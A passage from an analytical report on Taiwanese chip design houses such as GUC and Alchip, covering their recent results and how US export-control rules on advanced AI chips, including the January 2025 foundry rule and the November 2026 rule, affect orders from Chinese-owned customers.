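Alchip shows what can happen when a large customer's orders stop. Its revenue fell about 40% in 2025, to US$992 million, mainly because it had missed a product generation at its top customer, according to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. S&P Global (2026) put Alchip's 7nm sales that year at NT$15.6 billion, down 51.9%, as an old AI accelerator neared its end. Sales at 5nm and below grew 32%, but this made up for less than a quarter of the lost 7nm sales.

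Alchip's gross margin reached 42% in the fourth quarter because NRE made up more of its sales. This is the same pattern as in the worked project's second column, but across a whole company. The high margin helped limit the fall in net income to 11%, leaving it at US$179.5 million. Even in this bad year, Alchip was more profitable than GUC, which earned about US$120 million on slightly higher revenue.

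Alchip had planned for a weak start to 2026, expecting 80% of the year's revenue to come in the second half, after shipments of a 3nm accelerator had begun. It had also won back the top customer. Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) attributed lower sales of cryptocurrency chips to capacity shortages. Faraday, the design house in which United Microelectronics invested, also started 2026 more weakly than GUC, which DIGITIMES (2026) called the sector's standout performer in February. GUC's lead over Alchip may owe a lot to timing, since GUC's large 3nm products reached volume production first.

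In June 2026 there was talk of a tie-up between GUC and its competitor MediaTek. MediaTek could have contributed its ability to take on very large programmes, and GUC its physical-design engineers and HBM interfaces. But other customers might have worried about handing their designs to a partner of MediaTek, and TSMC would have had to explain why its affiliate was siding with one TSMC customer against the rest. Quartr's summary of GUC's third-quarter results mentions no deal, and the growth it reports came from turnkey sales.

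## Taking on a Chinese customer under US export controls

A design house offers a Chinese company that wants an advanced chip the same things it offers any other customer: layout engineers, IP blocks that already work on TSMC's processes, and an established TSMC account. The account may matter more to a young Chinese firm than to most customers, because TSMC scrutinizes an unknown buyer more closely than a design house it has supplied for twenty years. But ordering through a design house can also hide who the chip is for, and the US increasingly uses export rules to prevent that.

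### Alchip, Phytium and GUC's business in China

Alchip had the best-known Chinese customer of this kind, Phytium, which develops Arm-based processors. Alchip did design work for Phytium and had TSMC make the chips. Phytium accounted for 39% of Alchip's revenue in 2020. In April 2021 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put Phytium on its Entity List, linking it to supercomputers used by China's military. Companies need a licence to supply organisations on the list. The bureau did not accuse Alchip of breaking any rule, but Alchip stopped the shipments and lost its largest customer.

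GUC has subsidiaries in Shanghai and Nanjing, and Chinese customers used to provide a substantial part of its revenue. Most of GUC's growth in 2026 probably came from the United States, so China's share has likely fallen even if Chinese customers still order as much as before. Sales by country are only a rough guide to GUC's exposure, because a Chinese-owned firm can order through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the US rules depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

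### Sophgo and Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC had stopped supplying it in 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC cut Sophgo off and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

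TSMC had the layout and made the wafers, but a layout does not identify the final buyer, and TSMC apparently did not know where the dies would end up.

No known official finding or major news report links GUC to the Sophgo case or to any other diversion of chips.

### The January 2025 foundry rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously relied mostly on warning signs. BIS (2022) suggested that foundries compare new customers' layout files with files they had received from companies on the Entity List. In 2023 it added a warning sign for products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS (2025) then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that customers could lie about performance in ways foundries would struggle to detect. Its new rule is therefore based on facts that a foundry or packaging company can check.

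The chips that BIS most wants to control fall under an entry in its regulations called 3A090.a. The entry uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step counts as two operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, which is enough to make a data-centre chip subject to export controls. A TPP of 1,600 is enough if the chip's performance density (its TPP divided by its die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92.

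Under the 2025 rule, a foundry or OSAT must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14nm or below is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. The same goes for any logic chip with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that TSMC uses from 16nm onwards. The foundry or OSAT then needs a licence to ship the chip unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

- **Trusted designer:** an approved or authorised designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, and both show that the chip falls outside 3A090.a. This route has no transistor limit.
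- **Packaging by the foundry:** the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It then attests that the transistor count is below the limit.
- **Packaging by an approved OSAT:** an OSAT on BIS's list packages the chip and gives the same attestation. The original list had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor and TSMC itself.

The transistor limit applies to the whole package, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting one processor into several chiplets in the same package. The limit rises over time for packages without HBM.

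| Shipment completed in | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The rule gives no higher limit for 2028, so on a strict reading the limit for packages without HBM falls back to 30 billion that year. This looks like a drafting mistake.

Even after a successful rebuttal of the presumption, the controls still apply if the chip's actual performance puts it in 3A090.a. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), an advanced chip going to a company with a Chinese parent also needs a licence, wherever that company is.

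### Is GUC the designer, or is its customer?

The presumption applies to foundries and OSATs. GUC is probably neither, because it has no fabs and buys packaging and testing from others. The rule affects GUC mainly through TSMC, which must know who designed a chip before it can use the trusted-designer route.

BIS never defined "designer", the company whose statement about a chip's performance a foundry or OSAT may accept, although the 2025 rule added definitions of "foundry" and "OSAT". If a Taiwanese design house such as GUC counts as the designer of every chip it orders, a Chinese customer could avoid the transistor limit by hiring one, but not if the customer itself counts as the designer.

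GUC has a reasonable claim when the customer brings only a written specification, because GUC then designs the architecture and logic and knows the chip's performance firsthand. The claim is much weaker when the customer brings a netlist, as VSORA did for Jotunn8, because the customer has already fixed the number of arithmetic units and GUC mainly decides where they go. When the customer brings a finished layout, GUC has designed nothing. This distinction fits BIS's decision to bar companies with no design or packaging experience from its approved lists, reasoning that they can't vouch for chips they haven't designed, assembled, tested or packaged themselves.

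The rule's purpose also counts against treating GUC as the designer of a Chinese customer's chip. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips by ordering through firms that might misrepresent them. For each authorised designer, TSMC must state on a form whether any other party to the transaction is located or headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. If GUC filled the designer's role for a Chinese customer, TSMC would have to answer yes and resolve this warning sign before going ahead.

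In its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to clarify many details, including whether non-functional "dummy" transistors count towards the limit, but it did not ask about design houses. GUC would be wise to assume that the company behind the order is the designer unless BIS tells it otherwise in writing.

### GUC's status under the rule

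Neither GUC nor Alchip was among the 33 companies on BIS's original list of approved designers. Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek were, which gives these larger rivals an advantage when a customer needs a supplier whose assurances TSMC can accept. The list also included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. If one of them designs a chip and hires GUC for the layout, that company can vouch for the chip, so GUC's status matters much less.

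GUC could still be an authorised designer. This status was open to companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, with no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, if they gave TSMC information to pass on to BIS. GUC meets the location and ownership conditions.

The status was due to become temporary on 13 April 2026. Six days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, so GUC did not lose its eligibility in April. From the new date, a company stays authorised only if it has applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after it applied. If GUC applied on the last day of 2026, it would be covered until about 29 June 2027. After that, it would need to be on the approved list, or TSMC would have to use another route for chips that GUC itself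 designs.

A customer planning to ship chips in the second half of 2027 should therefore ask GUC whether it has applied and when. Western customers should ask too. A French start-up such as VSORA may have to apply in its own name if it is the designer.

### What changed on 19 November 2026

BIS presented its next rule as a measure on remote access to AI chips, and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), concentrates on data centres in third countries that rent computing power to restricted users. The rule also changed the position of foundries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

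Before the foundry rules changed, Samsung and several South Korean packaging firms had used the old routes. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS closed both packaging routes to designers located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or with an ultimate parent there. BIS also closed them to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which can now use only the trusted-designer route. A Singaporean company with no Chinese parent can apply for approval, but BIS does not consider applications from companies with a Chinese parent.

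TSMC soon told its staff to stop affected orders at 16nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to two people quoted in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese designers can generally still use 28nm and 40nm, as long as their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC publicly said only that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable.

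The conditions on 28nm and 40nm chips go further than the BIS presumption, which doesn't cover ordinary planar chips at those nodes. TSMC may want to avoid another Sophgo case, or it may worry that a customer could combine many older dies with fast memory.

The part of the guidance on intermediaries matters most to GUC. TSMC now checks a customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, even when the order comes through an intermediary in Taiwan, such as a design house ordering for a Chinese company. TSMC appears to have decided that GUC's name on an order is not enough, however the law defines "designer".

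GUC can still offer Chinese customers design work and finished chips at older nodes, but products at 16nm and older made up only about 22% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The 16nm products now need a licence if the designer is Chinese-owned.

### One chip under both rules

Suppose a Chinese-owned company designs a 7nm chip with 25 billion transistors and no HBM. The chip performs 150 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,200, well below the control thresholds. The company gives GUC a netlist, GUC orders the wafers from TSMC, and nobody involved is on the Entity List.

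| | Before 19 November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must TSMC presume it is a controlled AI chip? | Yes, because it is a 7nm chip | Yes |
| Can the designer vouch for it? | No, because its parent is Chinese | No |
| Can TSMC package it and attest to the count? | Yes, 25 billion is below the limit | No |
| Can an approved OSAT do the same? | Yes | No |
| Result | TSMC can ship without a licence | TSMC needs a licence unless an exception applies |

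The chip and its performance are the same in both columns. The chip's lack of HBM makes no difference either, because the old limit in 2026 was 30 billion with or without HBM.

Even under the old rule, a foundry could overestimate a chip's transistor count. BIS lets it estimate the count by multiplying the die area by the highest transistor density the node allows. For TSMC's 7nm process, that density is about 91 million per square millimetre by outside estimates, but real processors are less dense. Nvidia's A100, a 7nm AI processor, has about 66 million. At the A100's density, a chip with 25 billion transistors would measure about 380 mm², and the estimate would be nearly 35 billion. TSMC would then have to use BIS's second method and count the transistors in the layout file.

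If GUC were the designer, the result from 19 November could be different. As an authorised designer, GUC could state the chip's TPP, and TSMC could rely on that statement. But if the customer supplied the netlist, GUC's claim to be the designer would be weak, and TSMC would be unlikely to accept it because of its new checks.

The timing of the rule could hurt both companies. A customer that taped out this chip in the summer has already paid for the design and masks, but may be unable to receive the product. GUC may keep the NRE but lose the turnkey sales. BIS gave a 30-day grace period only to qualifying shipments already in transit. A contract with a Chinese-owned customer should therefore specify who pays for work in progress if the rules change or BIS refuses a licence.

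### Does the tighter rule make sense?

BIS has a good argument that counting transistors is not enough. The A100 has 54.2 billion transistors, a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 mm², so its performance density is about 6.0. A chip with half the transistors, TPP and die area would have 27 billion transistors and a TPP of about 2,500, at the same density. It would pass the old transistor test but still be a controlled AI chip, because its TPP exceeds 1,600 and its density exceeds 5.92. The foundry would need reliable performance figures to notice this, but the figures come from the designer, who has a reason to lie about them.

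Shell companies make this harder to police. BIS said in 2025 that it had seen persistent attempts to evade its controls through intermediaries. The Korean report describes the new rule as a response to Chinese firms using front companies in South-East Asia. Some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7nm process just before 19 November, according to another source quoted by Reuters. Before the new rule, a US House member had called on the government to enforce the 2025 version, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

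The main burden falls on chips that have little to do with AI training. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, pointed to processors for phones, televisions and cars, many of which use 16nm or newer processes. BIS argued in 2025 that a foundry that packages a chip will "know definitively" whether it exceeds the transistor limit. That is still true, and if a television chip has five billion transistors, the count alone is strong evidence that it isn't a large AI processor.

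The Semiconductor Industry Association had already objected to the burden of the 2025 rule. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, or at least those without HBM or similar connections between dies. It also wanted exemptions for multi-project wafers, which typically yield a few hundred dies per design, and for foundries' own test chips. It complained that an approved OSAT had to attest to the final package before receiving the wafers. The association also warned that foreign buyers would replace US technology with products outside US control.

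These objections are stronger now that affected designers have lost both packaging routes. An exemption for small chips with neither fast memory nor die-to-die links would spare most consumer products, and it would be hard to build a competitive AI system from the exempt chips. BIS could still add such an exemption after the comment period.

Taiwan also has its own export controls. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need government permission to send them strategic goods. A US licence does not replace that permission, so GUC could need approval from both governments for the same shipment.
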